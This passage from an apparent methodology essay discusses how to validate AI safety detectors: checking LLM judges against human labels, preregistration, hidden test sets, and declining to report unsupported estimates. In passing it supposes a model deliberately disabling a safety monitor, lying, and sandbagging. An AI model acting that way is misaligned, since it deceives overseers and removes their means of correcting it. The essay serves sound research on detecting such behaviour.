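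Checking a judge against even a very small set of human labels can prevent a serious mistake. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) compared a judge with human labels on 54 cases and found that, for most types of label, the judge did little or no better than giving the same answer every time. Comparing judges with each other is easier but less informative. In *SciIntBench* (2026), two LLM judges agreed on 96% of more than 20,000 responses, but each matched the majority of three human annotators on only about 91% of a smaller sample.

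Expensive labels are an acceptable reason to report an imprecise result, such as "recall is somewhere between 60% and 98%", but not to report a precise result without enough labels to support it, or a result that depends on a judge nobody has tested.

Exploratory researchers can reasonably skip a formal plan and a realistic test population if they claim only that a method deserves further testing, because demanding a large trial of every early idea could stop many from being tried. NeurIPS (2026) allows for such work, with one category for highly novel ideas that are too broad to validate in one paper and another for negative results. Researchers who report a headline detection rate still need the plan and the realistic population. Even exploratory papers should report the number of variants, which takes little effort to record. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) warns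 that unverified intuition can mislead interpretability researchers, and an exploratory paper can reduce that risk by stating what result would count against its idea.

The third objection is correct that one verified case proves that something exists. If a log shows a model deliberately disabling a safety monitor, the researcher can reject the claim that models never do this without a larger sample or an estimate of prevalence or recall. But the claim then depends entirely on that one label being correct, so a case flagged by an LLM judge proves nothing until somebody has checked it.

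One verified lie is enough to show that a model has lied, but it is weak evidence that the probe that flagged it can detect lies. A probe that flags answers at random will eventually flag a real lie. Showing that a probe detects lies requires reporting how often it flags lies and how often it flags honest answers.

Interpretability papers can treat evidence that one mechanism exists as evidence that it is the only one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* explains that an intervention can show that some set of components affects a behaviour. Calling that set "the mechanism" also implies that no other set would do, which requires evidence against the alternatives. Trott distinguishes describing a single model, for which one model is enough, from generalising to others. To generalise, researchers have to say which models they are generalising to and why the ones they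 studied represent them, but the field has no agreed idea of a representative sample of language models.

### Preregistration, hidden tests and abstention

Preregistration means filing a dated, public plan before seeing the results. For a detector, the plan would fix the claim, the test data, the threshold, the main measure, the rules for excluding cases and the result that would count as success. Hair and colleagues published their protocol and analysis code before learning which manuscripts belonged to which group, and later listed their departures from the protocol. Researchers can still run exploratory analyses after filing a plan if they report them separately, as Al Zami and colleagues did with their lie detectors.

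Preregistration is more convincing when the test data don't exist yet or somebody else holds them. If the data are public, a team can run a probe on them in minutes and file its plan afterwards, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

A hidden test set provides that protection if the organisers limit the number of attempts. Otherwise, entrants can tune their detectors to the scores they receive. Hiding the data also prevents outsiders from finding wrong labels, so organisers should release the cases after the contest. Neither method corrects for a difference between the test population and the one in the claim.

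Sometimes researchers should give no figure. Hair and colleagues ran no statistical test where fewer than ten manuscripts were relevant. Coakley and colleagues dropped three kinds of documentation because their language model could not identify them reliably enough, and seven more because the hand-labelled papers contained too few examples of one answer. They still estimated that 64% of papers from 2024 were reproducible, using results from an earlier study of 22 papers. In that study, six of seven papers with open code and data were reproducible, as were five of 15 with open data alone. Coakley and colleagues showed the resulting uncertainty and called the estimate highly uncertain, but omitting the estimate would also have been defensible.

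In the sandbagging example, precision at a prevalence of 1% could range from 4% to 100%, so the team would do better to write "not estimated". It could also state what a useful estimate would require. If the true recall is 90%, about 330 independent honest answers with no false alarms would show, with 95% confidence, that at least half of the alarms at that prevalence would be real.
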